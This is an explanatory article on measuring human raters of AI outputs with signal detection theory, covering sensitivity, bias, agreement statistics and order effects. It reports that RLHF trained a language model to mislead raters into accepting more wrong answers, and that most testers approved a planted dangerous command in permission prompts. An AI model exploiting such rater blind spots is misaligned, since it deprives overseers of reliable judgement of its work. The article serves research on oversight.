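# Measuring human raters' sensitivity, bias and calibration when judging AI model outputs

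## What human ratings are used for, and why agreement does not show they are right

A rater is a person who judges an AI model's output, for example by deciding whether an answer is correct, whether a program works, or which of two replies is better. Researchers also call them annotators, labelers, evaluators or overseers. Raters differ in how well they can tell good output from bad, which way they lean when unsure, and how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Psychologists can measure each of these separately.

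*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the work raters do. Each rater had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right. The question was about a story of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the rater also saw the output of a language model, which picked one answer and argued for it. Reading the story alone would take about fifteen minutes at an ordinary speed, so the rater had to skim, look for a relevant passage, and decide how far to trust the model's argument. The 35 raters had relevant experience, as they were native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They also had a reason to try, because they earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

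### Training, evaluation and approval

Developers use such judgements in three ways. The first is training, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks into four steps. First, raters compare outputs that a model gave to the same prompt and record which they prefer as a preference label. Second, if several raters judged the same outputs, the developer combines their labels, for instance by majority vote. Third, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict from these labels how much raters would favour any output, including outputs no one has rated. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher on the reward model, usually with a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. A popular variant, direct preference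 optimization, trains the language model directly on the labels, without a reward model.

This procedure assumes, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains, that one response has a fixed probability of winning against another and that disagreement among raters is random variation around that probability. If so, adding raters always makes the label less noisy. But the assumption excludes errors that most raters share, and preference datasets seldom make it possible to look for such errors because they do not reliably include even the raters' identities.

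Ratings also serve as test scores. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and game development. Raters judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work in place of the professional's. On arena websites, users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better reply. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes 12,652 such votes on models that search the web.

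The last use of human ratings is to approve work in progress. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and the user's click is a rating that decides whether the command runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

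Human ratings come from two basic tasks. In an accept-or-reject task, the rater sees one output and decides whether it is good enough. In a choice task, the rater sees two outputs and picks one. The Remote Labor Index uses both, because nearly all the early agents failed nearly all the projects and only a direct comparison could show which agents had come closer to succeeding. A rater can correctly prefer the better of two wrong answers, but the preference label does not record that both were wrong.

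### Gold labels and the four outcomes

Scoring a rater requires an answer to compare their judgement with, called the gold label. In the story task, it came from three to five people who read without a time limit. Wen and colleagues also ran a programming task, in which raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. There, the gold label depended on whether the program passed all of its tests, 34 on average. Gold labels can also be wrong, but far more work goes into them than into the judgement being scored.

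With a gold label in hand, an accept-or-reject judgement has four possible outcomes:

| | The output is flawed | The output is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater rejects it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Rater accepts it** | Miss | Correct acceptance |

The names come from signal detection research, and the signal here is the flaw. Approving a wrong answer is therefore a miss in this table. Usage varies between studies, and Wen and colleagues call the same error a false positive.

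The obvious summary is accuracy, the share of judgements that match the gold label. The trouble is that accuracy depends on how many outputs are flawed. If that share is *p*, then

accuracy = *p* × hit rate + (1 − *p*) × (1 − false-alarm rate).

If 5% of outputs are flawed, a rater who approves everything without reading is 95% accurate, with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of zero. A careful rater who catches 80% of the flaws and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound outputs is only 89.5% accurate (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.90). If half the outputs are flawed, the careful rater scores 85% and the other 50%, although neither has changed how they work. Accuracy combines the hit rate and false-alarm rate into one number, but both rates are needed to compute a rater's sensitivity (d′) and criterion, the point at which the rater starts to reject.

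A 97% approval rate for permission prompts does not show that people are careless, since most commands are probably harmless and should be approved. To learn whether people were looking, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. This is a hit rate, which cannot be calculated from an approval rate alone. A tester who approved fifty harmless prompts and the dangerous one would have been right 98% of the time. The exact hit rate may not carry over to ordinary users, because the testers were not working on code they cared about and Anthropic published the result while arguing for its own automated check.

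### What agreement between raters leaves out

Gold labels are expensive, so developers often check raters against each other. The crudest figure is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same verdict. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics, warns that this can overestimate reliability: two people who both say "fine" to nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa corrects for that by taking the agreement beyond what the raters' own verdict rates would produce by chance, as a fraction of the most that was possible beyond chance:

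κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a ranking. For *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, two native speakers labelled model outputs as correct, incorrect or hallucinated. They agreed on 94.0% of the outputs from Qwen3-235B and 91.5% of those from GPT-4.1, yet kappa was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.84 for GPT-4.1. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 86% agreement on Qwen's outputs and 47% on GPT-4.1's. *FFE-Hallu* attributes the high raw agreement on Qwen to its fabrications being easy to spot, and adds that fluent, plausible errors are harder to judge. That may well be true, but kappa was lower for Qwen, and a simpler explanation is that most of Qwen's outputs received the same label.

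Similar arithmetic weakens a figure in the *Remote Labor Index*. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement on whether work was acceptable and take it as a sign of high reliability. At the time, raters were accepting between 0.8% and 2.5% of each agent's work. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree on 0.025² + 0.975², or 95%, of them. This does not mean that the raters were guessing. Kappa can't be calculated from the published acceptance rates, because it depends on how often individual raters accepted work and those rates come from majority votes among three raters. If each rater accepted 5%, chance agreement would be 90.5% and kappa about 0.41. The team also audited every deliverable that raters had marked as successful, which helps catch bad work that was accepted but not good work that was rejected. By July 2026 the best agent's rate had risen to 15.8%,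 according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. If individual raters accept work at that rate, chance agreement is about 73%, and 94.4% agreement would be much stronger evidence of reliability.

Kappa corrects only for chance agreement. Suppose that of 100 answers, 20 are wrong and clumsily written, 20 are wrong but fluent, and 60 are right. If two raters reject only the clumsy ones, they agree on every item and kappa is 1, even though both missed half of the errors.

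Something close to this happened in Wen and colleagues' experiments. On the programming task, one rater's verdicts correlated with another's at 0.63, but with the truth at only 0.49. If raters made their errors independently, the correlation between two of them should be about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The excess must come from something raters share besides the truth. One likely source is the way they checked the programs. In a pilot study, raters tried each program on an average of 2.4 simple test cases, and a program can pass those and still be wrong.

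On the story task, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted also rose, from 46.7% to 70.2%, after RLHF with a reward model trained on arena votes. A few gullible people cannot account for the rise, because 76% of the raters made more errors than before. Adding raters would not help at that error rate, because three people who each miss 70.2% of wrong answers would approve 79% of them by majority vote, even if they erred independently.

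AI judges show the pattern more clearly. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), fourteen language models checked whether labels were valid, and all fourteen missed the same 26% of the invalid ones. If their errors were independent, each model would have to miss about 91% of invalid labels for that to happen. Statistical methods can estimate raters' ability without gold labels, but they have to assume something about how raters' errors are correlated, and results like these show how much the estimates depend on that assumption.

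How easily people share an error seems to depend on who they are and what they are judging. Miroyan and colleagues found that arena voters favoured replies with more citations, and that irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim they were attached to (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 in a statistical model of the votes). The analysis is correlational and covers about 800 conversations. Results from two later datasets differ. In *SciArena* (2025), where the questions concern scientific literature, voters clearly preferred correctly attributed citations, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges marked down replies whose citations did not match the reference list. Shared error is therefore a risk to test for in each setting, and measuring agreement does not reveal it.

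Comparing human ratings with a machine's does not show which are right either. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work where human raters had accepted 6.25%, and the Center treated the human figure as the truth. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives three possible explanations for such a mismatch: the model is wrong, the human label is wrong, or the material allows more than one defensible reading. The Center rightly bases its case for the human ratings on inspection of the work. In one project, GPT-5.5 had presented a generated image as a render of its 3D model, and catching that requires opening the 3D file, which automated judges still do badly.

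### Judgements of fact and judgements of taste

The ratings discussed so far have a right answer that does not depend on the rater, such as whether a program passes its tests. Whether a reply is too chatty depends at least partly on who is judging, and a high agreement score on such a question can be misleading. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) describe how researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by violence and worked hard to get their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll place rating tasks on a scale. At one end are things anyone can count, such as how often a name occurs in a document, where disagreement means that someone made a mistake. At the other are questions such as whether a text is sexist, where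 people draw on their own experience and disagreement is part of the finding.

Coyne distinguishes three models of what a rating is supposed to contribute. In the *extension* model, raters stand in for the developer and should answer as the developer would. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, in which the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened prospective raters for agreement with their own labels. In the *evidence* model, ratings are independent evidence about either a fact or what a community believes. In the *authority* model, raters act as a small representative assembly, and their verdict carries weight because of whom they represent, whether or not it matches any prior standard.

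What makes a rater sensitive depends on the model of what ratings are for. Under extension, a sensitive rater can tell what the developer would accept from what the developer would reject, so a rater with a perfect score reproduces the developer's mistakes. When ratings are evidence about a community, the truth is a proportion, such as 70% of people finding a phrase offensive. Raters can be wrong about that proportion only if they are predicting it, not if they are reporting their own reactions. Under authority, there is no error to detect, and Coyne considers both gold labels and agreement statistics inappropriate. Measures of sensitivity, bias and calibration require a standard independent of the rater, so they fit the evidence model best, especially when the evidence is about facts. Coyne places factual accuracy, such as whether an AI model got a medication dosage right, under evidence,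 and style under extension.

On matters of taste, one can at least check whether a rater's view is stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real opinion about. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But consistent raters can still measure different things, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

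In many real tasks, raters judge both fact and taste with a single vote. Miroyan and colleagues do not treat the winning reply in their arena as the correct one, because only the person who asked knows what they wanted. When three experts re-judged 100 of the votes, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. There is no way to tell how much of the remaining 32% was error and how much was preference. Coyne recommends splitting such judgements into separate dimensions and collecting each in its own way. Raters' verdicts on factual accuracy can then be marked right or wrong.

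## Sensitivity and response bias when a rater accepts or rejects one output

A rater who catches few flaws may be unable to see them, or may see signs of them but want stronger evidence before rejecting anything. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Engineers developed it in the early 1950s to describe how a receiver, such as a radar set, picks a signal out of noise. Psychologists adopted it in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, and a 1966 textbook by David Green and John Swets made it standard there. According to Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, researchers have since applied it to memory, baggage screening and the reading of medical images.

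### Two curves and a line

Suppose that a rater's overall impression of how wrong each output seems can be placed on a single scale. Flawed outputs usually seem more wrong than sound ones, but not always, because a sound output may contain a surprising claim, a flawed one may be fluent, and the same rater may read more carefully at some times than at others. A plot of how often each level of apparent wrongness occurs would therefore show two overlapping bell curves, one for sound outputs and one, higher on the scale, for flawed outputs. In the standard version of the model, both are normal distributions with the same spread.

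The rater draws a line on this scale and rejects whatever falls above it. The share of the flawed curve above the line is the hit rate, and the share of the sound curve above it is the false-alarm rate. If the rater moves the line down, both rates rise. The rater can catch more flaws without rejecting more sound work only if the curves are further apart.

Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the line, measured from the midpoint between the centres. Both follow from the two rates, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain in a standard guide:

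d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z(*p*) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The spreadsheet function for it is usually NORM.S.INV.

A d′ of zero means the curves coincide and the rater is guessing. A negative c means the line lies below the midpoint, so the rater rejects readily. A positive c means the rater accepts unless the evidence of a flaw is fairly strong.

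Imagine two raters who each judge 100 flawed and 100 sound answers:

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| z(hit rate) | 0.842 | 0.253 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.253 | −0.842 |
| d′ | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| c | −0.29 | +0.29 |
| Accuracy when 50% of answers are flawed | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy when 5% of answers are flawed | 61% | 79% |

A and B are equally good at telling flawed answers from sound ones, but A is readier to reject. When only 5% of answers are flawed, A's accuracy falls to 61% because of frequent false alarms, while B's rises to 79%. Asking A to be less strict would cost less than training A to spot errors, which a manager might choose on the basis of those figures alone.

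The hit rate of 13.6% in Anthropic's test of permission prompts is compatible with very different sensitivities. If the testers also refused 3% of harmless commands, d′ would be 0.78, and if they refused only 0.5% of them, it would be 1.48. If they refused harmless commands just as often as the dangerous one, it would be zero. (These figures treat all the testers as one rater, which causes problems of its own.)

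d′ can also be negative. WISE's *Signal Detection*, an online tutorial, gives the example of a construction worker who claimed that noise at work had left him totally deaf. In a hearing test he reported a sound on 50% of the silent trials but on only 10% of the trials with a sound, which gives a d′ of −1.28. A deaf man would have scored about zero, so he could evidently hear the sounds and was denying it. A rater of AI outputs could get a negative score honestly, if the wrong answers in the test were more convincing than the right ones.

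Published values of c follow different conventions. Landy measures the criterion from the centre of the no-signal curve, so subtracting d′/2 gives c as defined here. In Landy's worked example, an observer with 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 no-signal trials has a d′ of 1.17 and a criterion of 0.385, which is −0.20 when measured from the midpoint. The sign of c also depends on which response counts as "yes". *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who decide whether to take an AI's advice and treats accepting it as the "yes" response, so a negative c there means a readiness to accept.

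### The ROC curve

If a rater with fixed sensitivity moved the line from one end of the scale to the other, a plot of hit rate against false-alarm rate would trace a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. For a rater who guesses, the curve is the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. Greater sensitivity bends the curve towards the top left corner, where the rater catches every flaw and raises no false alarms. Raters A and B are at different points on the same curve.

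Researchers can obtain several points from one rater by asking for a graded judgement in place of a yes or no. Suppose a rater uses a five-point scale on 100 flawed and 100 sound answers:

| Rating | Flawed answers | Sound answers | Hit rate if the rater rejects at this rating or above | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (surely flawed) | 35 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 25 | 13 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
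| 3 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 13 | 25 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 1 (surely sound) | 7 | 35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A rater who rejected every output rated 4 or higher would have B's rates, and lowering that cutoff to 3 would give A's, so one person could have produced both sets of results under different instructions.

The area under the curve summarises sensitivity without reference to any particular line. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen flawed output seems more wrong to the rater than a randomly chosen sound one, which links it to tasks where raters compare two outputs. If the two normal curves have equal spread, the area is the share of a standard normal distribution below d′/√2. For a d′ of 1.10 that is 0.78, and joining the points in the table with straight lines gives 0.77.

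Extra points on the curve can also be used to check the assumption of equal spread. There is good reason to doubt it for AI outputs, since flawed answers range from absurd to nearly right and may well vary more than sound ones. Suppose the distribution for sound answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the distribution for flawed answers has a standard deviation of 1.5 and a mean 1.5 units higher. A rater who sets the cutoff at the mean for sound answers has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50, so the formula gives a d′ of 1.0. If the same rater moves the cutoff up to the mean for flawed answers, the rates become 0.50 and 0.07 and the formula gives 1.5, even though the rater's ability has not changed.

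To detect unequal spreads, researchers plot the z values of the rates. The points fall on a straight line whose slope is the spread of the sound curve divided by that of the flawed curve. A slope of 1 supports the standard model, and in this example the slope would be 0.67. The area under the full ROC curve is 0.80 wherever the rater sets the criterion, so it is the safer measure when spreads differ. Researchers cannot estimate the slope from a single pair of rates, and most studies of AI oversight that publish any rates publish only one pair per condition. A small difference in d′ between two groups with very different criteria is therefore weak evidence that one group is more sensitive.

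### Perfect scores and small samples

If a rater catches every flaw, the hit rate is 1 and z(1) is infinite. This happens often because tests of raters tend to contain few flaws. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the count of each of the four outcomes. The hit rate becomes (hits + 0.5) / (flawed outputs + 1), and the false-alarm rate becomes (false alarms + 0.5) / (sound outputs + 1). Some researchers correct only the extreme rate, but Landy cites 1995 work by Michael Hautus that found less bias when both rates are always corrected.

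The correction makes d′ depend on the number of outputs judged. A rater who rejects all 20 of 20 flawed answers and 2 of 20 sound ones gets a corrected d′ of 3.16. A rater who rejects all 100 of 100 flawed answers and 10 of 100 sound ones has the same raw rates but a corrected d′ of 3.84. Ranking raters with near-perfect scores is therefore unwise unless they judged similar numbers of outputs.

Sampling error is a bigger problem for ordinary scores. By a standard approximation, rater A's d′ of 1.10 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5, even after 200 judgements. With 20 flawed and 20 sound answers, the interval would be about 0.3 to 1.9. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to job candidates who check an AI's draft for unsupported statements. It recommends estimating sensitivity across several exercises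 because each exercise contains few errors.

### Where the line should be

A c of zero is neutral, but it is not always best. The best line depends on how common flaws are and what each kind of error costs. Given a particular impression, rejecting is the cheaper choice when

P(flawed) × cost of a miss > P(sound) × cost of a false alarm,

where both probabilities take the impression into account. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the output is flawed are the height of the flawed curve at that point divided by the height of the sound curve, times the overall ratio of flawed to sound outputs. The rater should therefore reject when the flawed curve is more than β times as high as the sound curve, where

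β = (share sound / share flawed) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Peh and colleagues use a fuller version that adds the benefit of each correct decision to the cost of the corresponding error.

It remains to convert β into a position on the scale. If the midpoint is zero, the curves have their centres at −d′/2 and +d′/2. Dividing one normal curve by the other at a point *x* gives e raised to the power *x* × d′. This ratio equals β at the best criterion, so

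ln β = c × d′, and the best c is ln β / d′.

If 5% of outputs are flawed, and accepting a flawed output is as bad as rejecting a sound one, the optimal β is 0.95/0.05 = 19 (ln β = 2.94). For a rater with a d′ of 1.10, the best c is then about 2.69. With that criterion, the rater would catch 1.6% of the flawed outputs, reject 0.06% of the sound ones, and be right 95.02% of the time. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 95% of the time. At this sensitivity, and if the two errors are equally bad, having the rater read the outputs is close to worthless.

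Now let a miss cost 19 times as much as a false alarm. The two ratios cancel, β is 1, and the best c is 0. The rater catches 71% of the flaws and wrongly rejects 29% of the sound outputs. For 1,000 outputs, 50 of them flawed, the costs are as follows, with one false alarm as the unit:

| Rater's policy | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if errors cost the same | Total cost if a miss costs 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
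| Approve everything | 0 | 50 | 50 | 950 |
| c = +2.69 | 1 | 49 | 50 | 935 |
| c = +0.29 (rater B) | 190 | 20 | 210 | 570 |
| c = 0 | 277 | 15 | 292 | 555 |
| c = −0.29 (rater A) | 380 | 10 | 390 | 570 |

Rater B, who leans towards accepting, still rejects far too many outputs if the two kinds of error are equally harmful. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, A and B do equally well, and moving either of them to the neutral line would reduce the total harm from errors by less than 3%. Greater sensitivity would help much more. With a d′ of 2.5 and equally harmful errors, the best c falls to 1.18, and the rater could catch 53% of the flaws while rejecting fewer than 1% of the sound outputs.

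People don't set their criteria this precisely. Landy reports that when experimenters change how common signals are or the penalties for errors, observers typically shift their criteria in the right direction but not far enough. One possible reason is that they misjudge the probabilities. In real jobs, the consequences of errors and the rarity of signals can also favor opposite criteria. A baggage screener should search readily because a missed bomb is a disaster, but bombs are so rare that almost every alarm will be false. Reviewers of AI outputs who see few serious flaws face the same conflict.

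In the model in *Beyond AI advice*, a person taking advice from an AI does best with a neutral criterion when the two are about equally accurate, and benefits from leaning towards the AI's advice when the AI is more accurate. Heavy reliance on an AI therefore does not by itself show poor judgement.

### Human oversight as error detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using this model to study people who oversee AI systems in high-risk settings. Laws and ethical guidelines call for such oversight to reduce risk, and the researchers argue that overseers can reduce it only if they reliably detect errors. The useful questions are then what affects overseers' sensitivity to errors and what affects their tendency to report an error given the same evidence. The proposal covers unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Measuring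 sensitivity to unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness, because d′ requires a gold label. An overseer might be good at noticing that a hiring system treated two similar applicants differently, yet do badly against a standard that compares acceptance rates between groups.

Langer and colleagues group the possible influences into those of the task, the AI system and the person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that an overseer looks for cues, such as an output that breaks a rule of the field or disagrees with an outside benchmark. The cues have to be available in time, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Hidden or delayed information, a poor interface, too little time and gaps in training all make this harder. In signal detection terms, these obstacles should mostly lower d′, because less evidence of the flaw reaches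 the person.

Gaube and colleagues also list prior beliefs and the perceived downsides of errors and interventions among the influences on interpretation. These correspond to the quantities in β, so they should mainly shift c. For instance, productivity targets that reward quick acceptance make each rejection worse for the reviewer. Such targets might also lower d′ if the reviewer starts to skim, so both d′ and c must be measured to tell what has changed. The distinction matters in practice because a warning about the danger of missed errors can shift a reviewer's criterion but cannot help the reviewer see a flaw that the interface hides.

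*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that the design of an AI tool can shift the criterion while sensitivity stays about the same. The 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. In the three designs with recommendations, c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than for people working alone, so participants needed less evidence to report a theme. When the AI helped without giving a recommendation, the change was small and not statistically significant. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the designs. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not predict their criterion.

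Benk and Miller describe the shift as a hidden bias that performance measures don't detect, and their data support this. Its implications for oversight are less clear because the signal in their calculation was the theme, whereas in the proposal by Langer and colleagues it is an error by the AI. A lower c here means that people said "present" more readily, which is different from saying "the AI is right" more readily. Each participant also made only ten judgements in training and ten in the test, so modest differences in d′ could have gone unnoticed.

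Studies that report only accuracy are harder to interpret. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and only 12.5% said afterwards, without prompting, that they had noticed the AI getting worse.

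Their accuracy could have fallen this much without their becoming worse at spotting the AI's mistakes. All the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right only when they overruled the AI, which makes their 58% accuracy a hit rate for AI errors. If they had overruled wrong advice at that rate from the start, their 81% accuracy in the first block would imply that they wrongly overruled correct advice 16% of the time, for a d′ of 1.2 and a c of 0.39. A participant who kept those rates throughout would show the same fall in accuracy because more of the advice was wrong in the last block. That block can't confirm this, because it had no correct advice from which to calculate a false-alarm rate, and because the researchers had also mismatched its sound and picture.

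The choice of measure may eventually matter for regulation. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to check this. An auditor can use a checklist, confirming for example that overseers are trained and that the system has a stop button, or can run an experiment to test whether overseers catch errors. Checklists take little effort, but an auditor who relies on one may certify oversight that does not work. Experiments take expertise and may not carry over from one setting to another. An experiment should also include sound outputs, because people can do well on a test that counts only caught errors by suspecting everything. For this reason, Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial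 test, put true but surprising statements next to the planted errors.

### Where the model breaks down

A rater may be good at finding one kind of flaw and poor at finding another. Suppose a rater catches 90% of invented citations and 20% of reasoning errors, and rejects 10% of sound answers. The rater's d′ is 2.56 for citations and 0.44 for reasoning. If the test contains equal numbers of both flaws, the overall hit rate is 55% and the overall d′ is 1.41. If nine in ten of the flaws are reasoning errors, the overall d′ is 0.67. The overall d′ therefore depends on the mix of flaws as well as the rater, and it may be badly wrong for a newer AI model that makes different mistakes.

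The remedy is to calculate a hit rate for each kind of flaw and compare each with the same false-alarm rate, as Landy describes for signals of different strengths. The criterion should be measured from the centre of the curve for sound answers, as Landy does, which puts it at 1.28 for both kinds of flaw. The formula for c instead gives this rater a criterion of 0 for citations and 1.06 for reasoning. That looks like two different attitudes, but the rater doesn't know in advance which kind of flaw an answer contains and can hardly apply a separate criterion to each.

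Some checking is also closer to all-or-nothing than the bell curves suggest. A person testing a program, for example, either finds an input that makes it fail or does not. Landy describes threshold models for such cases. In the simplest one, the rater finds the flaw with probability *q* and otherwise rejects at a fixed guessing rate, which is also the false-alarm rate. For the two raters in the table, this gives *q* = (0.80 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.67 for A and (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.50 for B. A is therefore better under this model, although the two were equally able under the bell-curve model. Graded ratings help decide between the models because a threshold model predicts an ROC made of straight lines.

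The model also treats the criterion as fixed, but experiments have found that it drifts within a session. In Benk and Miller's study, people who got recommendations, with or without an explanation, lowered their criterion between training and test. Drift acts like additional noise. If the criterion varies with a standard deviation half that of the curves, a true d′ of 1.10 will be measured as about 0.98.

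Pooling raters who use different criteria has the same effect, and it can be much larger. If two raters both have a d′ of 2, but one has a c of −1 and the other a c of +1, their hit rates are 0.98 and 0.50 and their false-alarm rates are 0.50 and 0.02. Averaging these rates gives 0.74 and 0.26, and a pooled d′ of only 1.28. Pooling can also make raters with no sensitivity appear to have some. Suppose two raters are guessing. One rejects 80% of all outputs and receives 90 flawed and 10 sound ones, while the other rejects 20% and receives 10 flawed and 90 sound ones. Their combined hit rate is 74% and their combined false-alarm rate is 26%, so their pooled d′ is also about 1.3.

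It is better to calculate d′ for each rater and then average. This requires every rater to judge a reasonable number of both flawed and sound outputs, which rarely happens in projects that spread their items thinly over many people. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) provides software for the individual calculations but argues for multilevel models, which estimate all the raters together while allowing each their own sensitivity and criterion. When individual data are sparse, such a model can use the group's data to improve each rater's estimates. It cannot recover raters' separate criteria if the dataset does not record who made each judgement.

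## Sensitivity and order bias when a rater chooses between two outputs

A rater who must pick the better of two outputs can't lean towards accepting or rejecting, but can still lean towards the first or the second output. Psychologists call this task two-alternative forced choice, and experiments often find that people do lean towards one position. Landy notes that many psychologists prefer the task because it has a reputation for being free of bias.

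### Comparing two impressions

Suppose the rater forms an independent impression of each output's quality, with a standard deviation of 1, and picks the output that seems better. If one output is better by d′, the difference between the two impressions averages d′. The variances of the impressions add up to 2, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2. A rater with no order bias therefore picks the better output with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a point.

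A rater who favours the first output will pick it even when the second seems slightly better. To separate this lean from sensitivity, let H be the rate at which the rater picks the first output when the first is better, and F the rate at which the rater picks the first when the second is better. Then z(H) and z(F) differ by twice d′/√2, which gives

d′ = [z(H) − z(F)] / √2

The formula for c is the same as in an accept-or-reject task, with H and F in place of the hit and false-alarm rates, so a negative c now means a bias towards the first output. Dividing by √2 puts d′ on the same scale in both tasks. Landy also defines a sensitivity for the choice task, which is √2 times larger, so figures from different studies are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

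Consider two raters who each judge many pairs in which the better output comes first half the time:

| | Rater C | Rater D |
|---|---|---|
| H (picks the first when the first is better) | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| F (picks the first when the second is better) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Share of all pairs in which the rater picks the first | 60% | 85% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| d′ | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| c | −0.26 | −1.16 |
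| Accuracy without the order bias | 60% | 69% |

D judges quality better than C, but D's strong preference for the first output hides this. C also prefers the first output, but so slightly that removing this preference would raise C's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

A small order bias generally reduces agreement very little. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), a paper on training models with AI feedback, compared an AI annotator's choices with human labels. The annotator agreed with the labels 63.03% of the time when the response people preferred came first and 69.30% when it came second. The difference is statistically significant, but the rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of 0.59 and a bias (c) of only 0.09. Without the bias, the annotator would still agree about 66% of the time, roughly its average across the two orders.

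When the order is random, the best c is always zero, because position is unrelated to quality. Choosing between two outputs is also easier than judging them one at a time. A rater with a d′ of 1.10 and no bias is right about 71% of the time when accepting or rejecting single outputs, half of them flawed, and about 78% of the time when choosing between a flawed output and a sound one. This assumes that the rater reads each output in a pair as carefully as a single output, which may not hold for long outputs under a time limit.

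### How strongly people favour a position

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code-editor extension that shows programmers two completions, one above the other, and counts accepting one as a vote for it. Users chose the top completion 86% of the time, although the order was random. If they had always chosen the better one, they would have chosen the top one about half the time. The extra 36 percentage points must be errors, so at most 64% of the votes went to the better completion, however one defines "better".

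Users may choose the top completion more often because accepting it takes a single key, Tab, while accepting the bottom one takes Shift and Tab. Chi and colleagues doubt that users pressed Tab automatically, because users took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top completion. Choosing the bottom one took 9 seconds, and longer when the two were similar, but similarity did not slow users who chose the top one. Perhaps many users read the top completion, found it good enough and did not read the other. If so, their votes are closer to accept-or-reject judgements of one output than to comparisons of two.

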